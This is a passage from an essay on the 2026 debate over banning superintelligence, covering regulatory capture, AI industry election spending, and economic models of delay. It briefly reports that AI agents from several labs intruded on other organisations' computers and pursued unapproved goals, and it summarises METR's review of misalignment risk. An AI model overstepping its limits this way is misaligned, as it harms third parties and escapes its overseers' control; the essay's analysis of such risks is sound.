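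Sacks cited a poll as evidence that the money had worked. In it, 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. The poll compares two countries at one moment. To show that donations caused the large gap, Sacks would need evidence that American opinion became more negative as the money arrived, and more so than in similar countries where the donors spent little.

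Other explanations are plausible. Most Chinese adults have seen new technology and rising incomes arrive together for decades. Their government promotes AI and controls the press, and some may hesitate to criticise national policy to a pollster. Americans have many reasons to think AI harmful that don't depend on the donors Weiss-Blatt lists. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, while "the billionaires" talk about something else. The British data in O'Donovan and colleagues' paper fit his description, since the public's three leading concerns were disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime. If a campaign about extinction had produced the mistrust, extinction would probably rank higher.

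Researchers' opinions are even harder to attribute to publicity, since they work with the technology every day. A sceptic could reply that AI Impacts also depends on donors. Grace accepts that funding is a reasonable concern in general, but says that money for such surveys is easy to find and that much of what she raised went to respondents to *reduce* bias. In any case, who paid for a warning has no bearing on whether it is true. The same reasoning applies to the counter-accusation by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, in *Import AI 431* (2025), that some people are spending "tremendous amounts of money" to convince the public that there is nothing to fear.

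### What Sacks said had been disproved

Sacks' August 2025 post, reprinted in full in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), is the most careful version of the claim that the predictions have failed. He made specific statements and added that "this could change". Sixteen months later, some of those statements have held up better than others.

| Sacks in August 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
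| The leading models perform alike, and companies keep overtaking one another | Still true |
| Models are specialising, and none is becoming all-knowing | Partly true: they have different strengths, but the leading ones are all general-purpose |
| There has been no rapid takeoff through self-improvement | No superintelligence yet, but progress is much faster |
| Models set no goals of their own and need heavy prompting and checking | Much less true |
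| Predictions of mass job loss are overhyped | Unsettled |

He also expected open-source models to sell well and start-ups to build specialised applications on top of the big models. These business forecasts have little to do with catastrophe. In *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, Lichtenberg (2025) cited some early evidence against his view on jobs, a survey that showed a surge in layoffs in July 2025, with nearly half of them connected to AI and "technological updates".

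His point about competition has held up best. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) that Google had taken first place on its index on 28 October. Anthropic was back in first place by mid-November. People who treated a single runaway model as the only way AI could go wrong were mistaken, but not everyone worried about AI thought this. Christiano, for example, had long expected progress to be spread across several developers.

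Sacks found this competition reassuring. He quoted the investor Balaji Srinivasan, who expected a balance of power between many combinations of humans and AI. Such a balance requires each company to control its own systems. Yet according to Hendrix, agents operated by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' computers over several months in 2026. Competition does not prevent such failures, and it increases the number of companies that could have them.

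The incidents also count against his statement that models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives. He may still be right in a strict sense, since developers and users give agents their tasks. But an agent that works for hours has to choose many intermediate goals, and some agents chose goals that nobody would have approved. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tries to measure how long agents can work. Its "time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reports that the horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and that public models now reach up to 27 hours, on a newer and harder set of tasks. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. Most of these tasks involve software and have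 answers that a computer can check, so a 27-hour horizon does not mean that a model can replace an employee for three days.

Some evidence also suggests that AI research has sped up. In November OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, although the usual scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. These are one company's figures, and they do not show how much of the improvement came from AI doing the research. But the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and the figures are what one would expect if the companies were right.

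Sacks was therefore right in August 2025 that no takeoff had happened, but his post is poor evidence about 2027. Professional forecasters had a similar problem. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that experts expected much slower progress than lab leaders, who were warning of imminent superintelligence. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. OpenAI's agents solved one, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026.

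In April and May 2026 the same panel predicted how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, a stricter test than METR's usual one. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours. Over nine months the experts raised their estimates of AI's importance only slightly, and their median date for AGI, under a demanding definition, was still 2050. Forecasters who underestimated how fast capabilities would improve could still be right that catastrophe is unlikely, but their record makes it hard to rely on their timetable as a reason to wait.

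### No catastrophe so far

The opponents' strongest evidence is that nothing resembling an AI catastrophe has happened. More than a billion people use AI, and the incidents of 2026 were break-ins that people discovered and survived. Some earlier alarms also look exaggerated in hindsight. Alexander, who defends Amodei's sincerity, describes him in his years at OpenAI as "anxious to the point of paranoia" and constantly insisting that the company's work was too dangerous to release, though the models of that period were weak by today's standards.

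METR has also given the opponents some support. Its October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was true. Because METR specialises in studying how these models fail, its judgement is evidence that anyone who says present models are likely to end civilisation has to address.

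But METR's main reason was that the models were not capable enough, rather than that Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. A safety margin that depends mostly on limited ability shrinks as models become more capable. At METR's doubling rate, time horizons would have grown by a factor of about two and a half between July and early December. Nobody knows how long a horizon a model would need to cause a catastrophe, so this growth can't be used to predict when one could happen. But because of it, a person can accept that risk was low in July and still want limits on later models.

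Sacks was unmoved in September 2026, when he told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), "I think this is becoming a panic". That is a fair reply to Yampolskiy's 99.9%, or to anyone who was sure that a single model would suddenly outrun the rest, but not to the median researcher in Grace's surveys, who puts the chance of disaster at 5% or 10%. Such a person expects things to go well but can still support a ban, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down. To answer them, an opponent has to argue that the chance is far smaller than they think, or that a ban would require giving up too much or fail to reduce it.

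## Regulatory capture and the record of money and positions

People who accept that AI could cause a catastrophe may still distrust a company that warns of one and then asks for regulation. Since 1971, economists have had a theory that supports this distrust.

### Stigler, Yandle and the charge against AI companies

In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that industries usually acquire the regulation they live under, and that it works mainly for their benefit. A rule that keeps out competitors may be worth millions to each firm while costing each customer a few dollars a year, so only the firms organise. They can supply the votes and money that politicians need, and in return they may get a subsidy, a barrier against new entrants, a curb on substitute products or help in fixing prices.

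Stigler's example of a barrier to entry was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not approved a single new major airline since 1938. He also tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be tighter where trucks threatened the railways' business and looser where many farmers owned trucks.

Bruce Yandle, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission, added a second group in a 1983 article, "Bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists wanted to ban Sunday sales of alcohol because they thought the sales were wrong. Bootleggers wanted the same ban because it shut their legal competitors for a day each week. A politician could quote the Baptists and please both groups. Yandle's account doesn't imply that the Baptists were mistaken, and a law may be good even if it enriches bootleggers.

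Andreessen borrowed the idea in June 2023, with AI executives as the bootleggers. He thought they would profit from a cartel of government-approved suppliers, protected from competition by start-ups and by open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. In October 2025, after Anthropic's Jack Clark published an essay about his fear of what AI was becoming, Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a frenzy of state laws that he said hurt start-ups.

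By July 2026 Sacks had a more specific complaint. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports that he objected to labelling Chinese open-source models as tainted by theft. American companies such as the coding start-up Cursor had built products on one of these models, and he said the label would put "a dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI. This complaint fits Stigler's theory well, since a free model is a substitute for a Claude subscription. But Anthropic's motives don't show whether anyone stole intellectual property to make the models.

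### Which restrictions would help the leaders

Capture theory predicts that incumbents will favour rules that burden their rivals more than themselves. AI restrictions differ greatly in how they divide that burden between incumbents and rivals.

Licensing fits the theory most easily, because a licence is a barrier to entry. Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, when OpenAI was well ahead of its competitors. He wanted it to cover only the most capable models, which would have spared ordinary start-ups. But a company trying to catch up with OpenAI would eventually have needed permission from an agency that OpenAI had helped to design.

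The worry about disclosure and auditing rules is that they impose fixed costs. In The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), the columnist Erick Erickson argues that a large company can easily absorb the cost of an audit but a start-up cannot, whereas legal liability grows with what a product does. The argument is sound for a rule that covers every company. It is much weaker if small companies are exempt, although a mid-sized company may then find it expensive to grow.

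Pacing with an antitrust waiver deserves more suspicion than either. Competitors who agree to produce less are ordinarily a cartel, and a shared limit on the pace of development could protect whichever lab was ahead when it began. It would also save the labs some training costs. The theory predicts that leaders will like the idea and followers will not. This is roughly what happened in September 2026, when the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace and Cohere's chief executive objected.

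A ban on superintelligence would weaken the leading labs rather than protect them. They would reach the limit first, and their advantage would shrink as rivals caught up. They would also lose the product that investors are paying for. Karpf notes that Anthropic has boasted of a $30 trillion market, and it is hard to see how a company could earn that much from tools for bounded tasks. Capture theory therefore predicts that the leading labs will oppose a ban, and none of them supports one. Opponents who say a ban would benefit Anthropic have to explain why Amodei rejects it.

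A ban would still favor today's leading companies if it stopped all new training but left existing models on sale, because they would keep both their customers and their lead. The pause on advanced AI in the Sanders–Casar bill poses some of this risk, and companies would have a strong reason to lobby the agency that wrote the rules for ending it.

### California's laws and a leaked bill

The companies had two chances in California to support the kind of rules they are said to want. The first was SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024. It would have required developers to write safety plans, undergo audits and be able to shut a model down. It mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so few start-ups would have had to comply. Investors replied that start-ups would still suffer if fear of liability stopped Meta from releasing open models.

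OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator all opposed SB 1047. Anthropic asked for amendments, got several, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported the bill. Newsom vetoed it that September. Contrary to what the simple capture story predicts, the two companies then leading the field, OpenAI and Google, had opposed a law that would have burdened hardly anyone smaller.

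SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, requires less. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. Its main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Amodei cited the exemption for smaller companies when he answered Sacks in October 2025. Anthropic endorsed the law, while OpenAI and Meta lobbied against it.

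Anthropic's support is consistent with regulatory capture, because the company already did most of what SB 53 requires. However, OpenAI and Meta had also published safety frameworks and would have found the law nearly as easy to comply with. Their opposition is easier to explain if they wanted fewer rules, or hoped for a milder federal law that would replace state laws.

Anthropic's critics got better evidence in October 2026, when Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates complained that it was weaker than the main bill already in Congress. It would not have required a licence for the evaluators who tested models, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, though The Next Web reported that Anthropic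 called this wording "not precise enough" and promised to change it.

The draft looks more like an attempt by a regulated company to keep its regulator weak than an attempt to keep start-ups out. Keeping a regulator weak is also capture in Stigler's sense, since an industry can benefit from mild rules as well as from rules that keep competitors out. The advocates feared that Anthropic would get too little regulation, which is nearly the reverse of Sacks' fear that it would get too much.

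Six weeks later, Amodei went further in his November essay. He proposed that government agencies, or third parties they license, test frontier models, and that the government be able to block even an internal training run. *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) describes this as close to a licence to train, with no need to show an imminent risk. Amodei also wrote that federal law should mostly set a minimum that states may exceed, and that complying with it should not protect AI companies from liability. He may have changed his mind after the backlash, or the leaked bill may have been what he thought Congress would pass. In either case, a power to stop training runs would bind Anthropic sooner than most of its rivals.

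### Who paid, and for what

The industry's election money goes mainly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns if they don't coordinate with candidates. The two largest super PAC networks focused on AI are Leading the Future, which favors light regulation and a single national standard, and Public First, which supports stronger safeguards. Meta has its own committees for state elections.

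| Network | Main known donors | Raised | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million together | $80.8 million, according to filings | $37.3 million by late November 2026 |
| Public First | Anthropic, $40 million that it says cannot go to elections; Dario Amodei, $1 million | $80 million by June 2026, according to the group | $20.8 million by July 2026 |
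| Meta's two main committees | Meta | $65 million | Apparently very little |

The figures for Leading the Future come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker that the writer Molly White builds from election filings. The committee's first-quarter report for 2026, filed with the FEC, lists $25.2 million in receipts, nearly all from two gifts of $12.5 million from Andreessen and Horowitz. The network announced a total of more than $140 million by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Some of the difference may be pledges, or money held by its affiliate Build American AI, a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors.

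Public First's money is harder to trace. The spending figure is from Citation Needed's *Networks*, and the $80 million is what its parent nonprofit, Public First Action, says it has raised, as reported in Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic (2026) says that both of its $20 million gifts to the nonprofit were for public education and policy work and cannot be used to influence elections. According to Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*, neither Anthropic nor the nonprofit disclosed this restriction on the first gift until after months of news coverage had assumed the money could be used for that purpose.

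The restriction matters less than Anthropic suggests, because a group that gets $40 million for education can spend its other donations on campaigns. But it does leave unclear who paid for the campaign advertisements. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reported that Anthropic was the nonprofit's only publicly identifiable donor. A movement that asks AI companies for transparency should be embarrassed by this.

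Meta launched its national committee in September 2025 to fight state bills it considered onerous, according to Axios' *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation* (2025). AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026) reports that Meta put $65 million in total into that committee and its Californian counterpart. An anonymous tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, listed both as dormant when Leading the Future had already spent $26.3 million, but found Meta active through other committees in Texas and Illinois. A large unspent fund can still influence legislators who fear it will be spent against them.

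The biggest contest was the June 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had helped write the RAISE Act, New York's law on advanced AI. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so defeating Bores did not gain the industry's investors an ally.

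According to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026), Leading the Future targeted Bores because he had pushed for a more aggressive RAISE Act than the one New York adopted. After Governor Kathy Hochul got legislators to weaken the act's reporting requirements and penalties, Leading the Future supported the law while attacking Bores, its co-author. This is fairly good evidence of an industry trying to shape its own regulation, and the people doing it were on the side that accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture.

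By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates that Leading the Future had backed had won their primaries, one had lost and two had yet to face voters. All of Public First's candidates had won except Bores. But these win rates are weak evidence of influence, because super PACs often give modest sums to candidates who are going to win anyway. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) describes this as a way to buy loyalty and improve the committees' win rates.

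AI super PACs did worse in the November general elections. Leading the Future's committees spent $5.2 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, according to Citation Needed. She lost to a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Public First had mixed results. White reports that it spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican who lost his seat, and $960,000 in an Alabama primary supporting a Republican who then lost the general election. Over the whole cycle, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats. The two main networks mostly stayed out of close general elections, which had received only 5% of their direct spending a few days before the vote, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

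These results do not clearly amount to a public verdict on the industry, although supporters of regulation have treated them as one. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, so a Republican in a close race might have lost with or without money from AI investors. Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, but people can oppose a data centre because of its noise or electricity use without having any opinion about superintelligence. The results do show that money from AI investors could not reliably buy a competitive seat, as Altman had said in October.

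None of this money was spent for or against a ban on superintelligence. CNBC found that both networks accept some guardrails and disagree most over whether federal law should override state law. Their filings show who paid to defeat regulation and, less completely, who paid to promote it, but they contain no sign that any company paid to support a ban.

### Slowing down without permission

Amodei's September proposal to pace frontier AI development asked for the government's help, partly because competitors risk breaking antitrust law if they discuss how fast each will move. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators.

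Sacks answered both of them within a day. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told them to go ahead, since they were the frontier and the easiest way for them to avoid superintelligence was to "agree not to build it". He rejected everything attached to the proposal. He said the companies should stop pretending that they needed antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel", and stop asking for an approval process to replace product liability. He thought lawsuits and customers already gave them enough reason to be careful. He also doubted that METR, the evaluator Amodei had suggested, was independent of Anthropic.

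This is a good challenge to anyone who says a product may end civilisation and keeps building it. No law requires a company to train its next model, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since shown that they can slow down a little on their own. Parekh reports that OpenAI disclosed in November that it had paused training of its most capable models in September. Parekh also reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the speed limit on self-improvement that it wants Congress to impose on everyone.

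If two labs are level and one stops for a year, the other still builds the dangerous system, perhaps a little later because it feels less pressure. The lab that stopped loses customers, researchers and influence over how the other behaves. Each lab may sincerely prefer that both stop and still find it pointless to stop alone. Amodei calls the result a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives", and Karpf agrees, though he shares few of Amodei's other views.

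Sacks advised the companies to *agree* not to build superintelligence, and an agreement between competitors to withhold a product is exactly the kind of conduct antitrust law covers. The legal risk was real. An antitrust suit against the four labs, alleging possible harm to paying subscribers, was under way by 21 September, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Even if the suit is weak, the companies' lawyers have to take it seriously.

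Product liability is also a poor substitute where the harm could be enormous, because it makes a company pay only after the damage, and no company can pay more than it owns. Liability is usually enough when a chatbot gives bad medical advice, but after the kind of disaster that worries supporters of a ban, there might be no court left to hear the case, or no company able to pay.

None of this shows that the labs need a broad antitrust waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks instead. The Justice Department already reviews planned collaborations on request and says whether it would challenge them, though its answer does not stop private lawsuits. Letting labs share safety findings and agree on evaluators would carry much less risk of a cartel than letting them agree on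 release dates. A ban passed by Congress would need no waiver, because companies that obey the same law have not made a deal with one another.

Karpf objects to the labs setting the pace at all. He thinks Amodei has only ever asked for regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, such as making everyone adopt tests that Anthropic already runs. He is especially doubtful about the evaluators. Bank supervisors can do their job, he argues, because the government places them in the banks and can impose severe fines, whereas evaluators at Anthropic would be there by invitation. If Anthropic's backers paid them as well as its engineers, they would depend on those backers, and if they earned a fifth as much, they would soon apply for jobs at the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

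Karpf and Sacks both distrust METR, but they want opposite things. Karpf wants the government to take charge, and he cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the agency could already be far more aggressive with AI companies. His objection to the evaluators is persuasive against a voluntary scheme but weaker against Amodei's November version, which would put government power behind the evaluators. It does not support less regulation, because the need for a regulator that the industry cannot capture is a reason to create a public authority with its own budget and staff.

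### Sincere beliefs and financial interests

In his October essay, Alexander calls the theory that companies invented the danger for profit clearly false. He points out that researchers outside the companies are just as worried. He also cites Amodei's part in an October 2013 debate about the risk from superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about it. At the time, Amodei did not work in technology, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. The transcript of the debate runs to 62 pages.

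By 2017 Amodei was working on safety at OpenAI. He told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he feared an arms race between AI developers and hoped to get them to cooperate. Page Hedley, an adviser he hired that year, suggested to OpenAI's executives that a coalition of labs might eventually coordinate with an international body. The 2026 pacing proposal is recognisably the same idea. Amodei cannot have thought of it to protect Anthropic's lead, because he did not co-found Anthropic until 2021.

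Alexander also points to people who gave up money to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions when he quit Anthropic in September 2026.

This refutes the claim that the fear was invented for marketing. It is weaker evidence against Sacks and Karpf's claim about the rules. A founder can be honestly afraid of AI and also come to believe, as his company grows, that the safest rules are the ones that suit it. Yandle's theory depends on sincere believers, and a sincere believer can also profit from the rules. Sincerity in 2013 does not show whether a clause drafted by Anthropic's lawyers in 2026 is fair to Cohere. The evidence also concerns Amodei far more than the other executives. In the same account of OpenAI's early years, Hedley recalls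 that Greg Brockman responded to the coalition plan by asking how the company could raise more money and win.

Brockman's later donations fit that memory. He and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, but by September 2026 Altman, who runs the same company, OpenAI, was endorsing a slower pace. It is therefore hard to infer OpenAI's position from these donations.

The interest test applies equally to opponents of regulation. Andreessen and Horowitz supplied $50 million of Leading the Future's $80.8 million, and their firm's investments would lose value under a ban. *Big Tech and Crypto Money Is Flooding the Midterm Elections* (Duong, 2026) reports that they and their firm also fund Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main political network. Leading the Future copied Fairshake's methods. Sacks was still the White House AI adviser when The New York Times reported in November 2025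 that he had kept stakes in at least 449 companies with ties to AI. He rejected the paper's suggestion that he was profiting from his position. Yann LeCun, the best-known scientist to dismiss the danger, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Parekh notes that Nvidia would lose sales under a cap on computing power. The capability limits that Amodei now prefers would not directly reduce its sales.

What these people own doesn't make them wrong. LeCun held his views long before he had this company, and if Amodei can defend himself on those grounds, so can LeCun. But someone who dismisses Amodei's warnings because of his shares has no consistent reason to trust Andreessen's reassurances.

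Erickson's column on the funding of the AI safety movement argues that the people who own Anthropic also pay for the campaign to regulate it, and names Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz. He says that Anthropic's Claude wrote nearly all of the column and agreed that the campaign looked orchestrated. This is weak support, since chatbots readily build a case that a user suggests. The column also gets some details wrong. Tallinn, not Moskovitz, led Anthropic's first large funding round. The column says Sanders introduced his bill within days of Coxon's resignation on 8 September, but Sanders and Casar had already announced the bill on 3 September.

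The overlap between investors and donors is still a fair reason to scrutinise any rule that Anthropic would find easy to meet. This concern does not apply to a ban in the same way. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised the Statement on Superintelligence, and the prohibition the Statement demands would probably destroy much of the value of his stake in Anthropic.

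## Economic models of abundance and the cost of delay

The argument that delay leads to deaths applies regardless of who owns the companies. Most people who die each year die of disease or ageing, because nobody yet understands the body well enough to save them. Millions of copies of a machine that outperformed every scientist could work on this problem without resting, and could also find cheaper ways to produce energy, housing and food. If the machine would succeed, postponing it by a year means that people die who would have lived. Their deaths would be as real as next year's road deaths, whose victims also can't be identified in advance.

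Andreessen had this in mind when he called such deaths "a form of murder". He thinks medicine is in the stone age compared with what people and machines could achieve together, and he lists deaths that AI could prevent, from car crashes to pandemics. Fortune (2023) replied by asking whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and what he made of the lives that AI might end. The accusation of murder fails because AI might also end lives. A regulator who holds back a drug for another trial is not a murderer, even if the drug turns out to work, because nobody knew beforehand whether it would cure patients or kill them.

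Daniel Castro, the president of ITIF, made a more sober case against the Sanders–Casar bill. He argued that politicians worried about affordability should not ban one of the most promising ways to lower costs, and that safety research should proceed alongside more capable AI. He also contrasted benefits that are "already tangible" with dire risks that mostly "remain speculative". But the tangible benefits come from existing AI. The additional benefits of superintelligence are as speculative as its dangers, since nobody has built it. Castro's argument is stronger against the bill's pause on advanced AI, which could delay improvements to products that people use now.

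Supporters of a ban accept that it would mean losing some of AI's benefits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a detailed treaty proposal, would postpone the technology, possibly for decades, and acknowledges that this "forgoes beneficial AI capabilities". Supporters and opponents disagree about how large the loss would be and how much safety the delay would provide.

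### Jones on growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. He supposes that advanced AI would raise growth (g) to 10% a year, about five times the American average of the past 150 years, but that each year of using it would carry a probability δ of killing everyone. Society must choose T, the number of years to use it. After T years, consumption would have grown by a factor of e^(gT), and humanity would have survived with probability e^(−δT).

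The answer depends on how much more consumption is worth to people who already have plenty. Jones uses a standard utility function:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ), or u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1

Here c is consumption per person, and γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Being dead has a utility of zero, and the constant ū makes being alive better than being dead. When γ is above 1, utility can never exceed ū, however rich people become, but when γ is 1, utility has no upper limit.

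Society should keep using the AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the ratio of growth to risk:

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g / δ

Jones puts v at about 6 for the United States today, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and consumption per person is around $40,000. If δ is 1%, then g/δ is 10, and society should use the AI until v rises from 6 to 10. With γ = 1, v rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption must grow 55-fold. That takes 40 years and brings a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ = 2, v equals 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today's. It reaches 10 when c is 11/7, or 57% more than now, which takes four and a half years and brings a 4% chance of extinction. If δ is 2%, g/δ is only 5, which v already exceeds, so society should not use the AI at all.

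Jones says he made up both values of δ, so these results show what the decision depends on but do not settle it. His second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk when society adopts the AI, and he uses it to calculate the highest risk worth taking. He assumes that without AI, consumption would grow by 2% a year and 1% of people would die each year.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
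|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small gamble. Jones (2025) said in a later talk that people need more years to enjoy what they have rather than a fourth flat-screen television. Longer life justifies a larger gamble because it directly offsets the risk of death and is not limited by the ceiling on utility. The abundance argument is therefore much stronger as a claim about medicine than as a claim about prices, so Castro's appeal to affordability is the weaker part of it.

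An accelerationist could insist that γ is 1 or less, but then any risk short of certain annihilation would be acceptable in exchange for infinite consumption, which Jones finds unappealing. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) similarly finds that, with realistic risk aversion, society may prefer to do without AI that does every economically valuable task better than humans if the risk of extinction cannot be reduced to zero. This result reverses only if utility can grow without limit, and even then society would pay a great deal to reduce the risk.

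Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, but acknowledges that many people would not. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) suggests one reason. People who care about their descendants can partly make up for their own mortality by having children, but extinction would kill their children too. Anyone who finds extinction worse for this reason should accept less risk than the table allows.

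The 2023 paper also leaves out safety spending and the option of waiting. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) covers safety spending. Americans' usual willingness to pay for safety implies that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head. In most of the cases Jones models, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk is justified even if future generations are given no weight. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) adds the option of waiting to Jones's 2023 model. An August 2025 correction to the code showed that some pause is best for certain parameter values.

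### Bostrom on when to launch

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped to start the debate, has written influential arguments for both caution and haste. In "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom (2003) estimated that every second of delay in colonising the local supercluster of galaxies loses more than ten trillion potential human lives. He still concluded that raising the chance of ever colonising it matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, while people can realistically change the date of colonisation by only years or decades. By his estimate, lowering that chance by one percentage point is as bad as a delay of more than 10 million years.

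He noted an exception for the "person-affecting" view, which is concerned with people who exist or will exist anyway. On this view, extinction is bad because it harms those people, not because it prevents further lives. Speed matters too, because they grow old while they wait.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out what this view implies. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that is otherwise fatal, since 170,000 people already die every day. He takes the average person to have 40 years left. Successful superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that a launch kills everyone, launching now raises life expectancy when

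(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure is less useful than it looks. Bostrom explains in a footnote that x can also stand for the share of people expected to die. By the same arithmetic, a launch would then be justified even if it were certain to kill 97 of every 100 people, so that the other three could live for 1,400 years each. Average life expectancy would rise, but hardly anyone would agree to it.

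His main model asks when to launch, not whether to. The initial risk p₀ shrinks at a rate r as safety research advances. People die at a yearly rate m₀ (1/40) before the launch and m₁ (1/1,400) after a successful one. If the launch comes after t years, the average person can expect to live for

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

The first term is the time people live during the wait. The second is the time they live afterwards, if they survive both the wait and the launch. The best date is

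t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or immediately, if this comes out at zero or less. With an initial risk of 20%, and research that removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best wait is eight months. With an initial risk of 50% it is more than nine years. At 5%, the median answer in one of Grace's surveys of AI researchers, waiting is worthwhile only if research removes more than about 37% of the risk in a year.

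That last threshold is too high because it is based on a constant death rate of one in 40 per year, which would mean about 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. The rate is right on average over people's remaining lives but much too high at the start. Using today's death rate lowers the threshold from 37% to about 12%. Short delays are therefore considerably less harmful than Bostrom's tables imply.

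Bostrom's other assumptions also affect the best launch date. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* include a case with a 50% initial risk that research reduces by only 1% a year. In the basic model, it is best to launch at once, but if people care 3% less about each successive year, it is best to wait 29 years. In a more realistic version, safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to examine. Bostrom sums up the resulting advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully. Amodei's objection to a pause in 2023 rests on the same idea.

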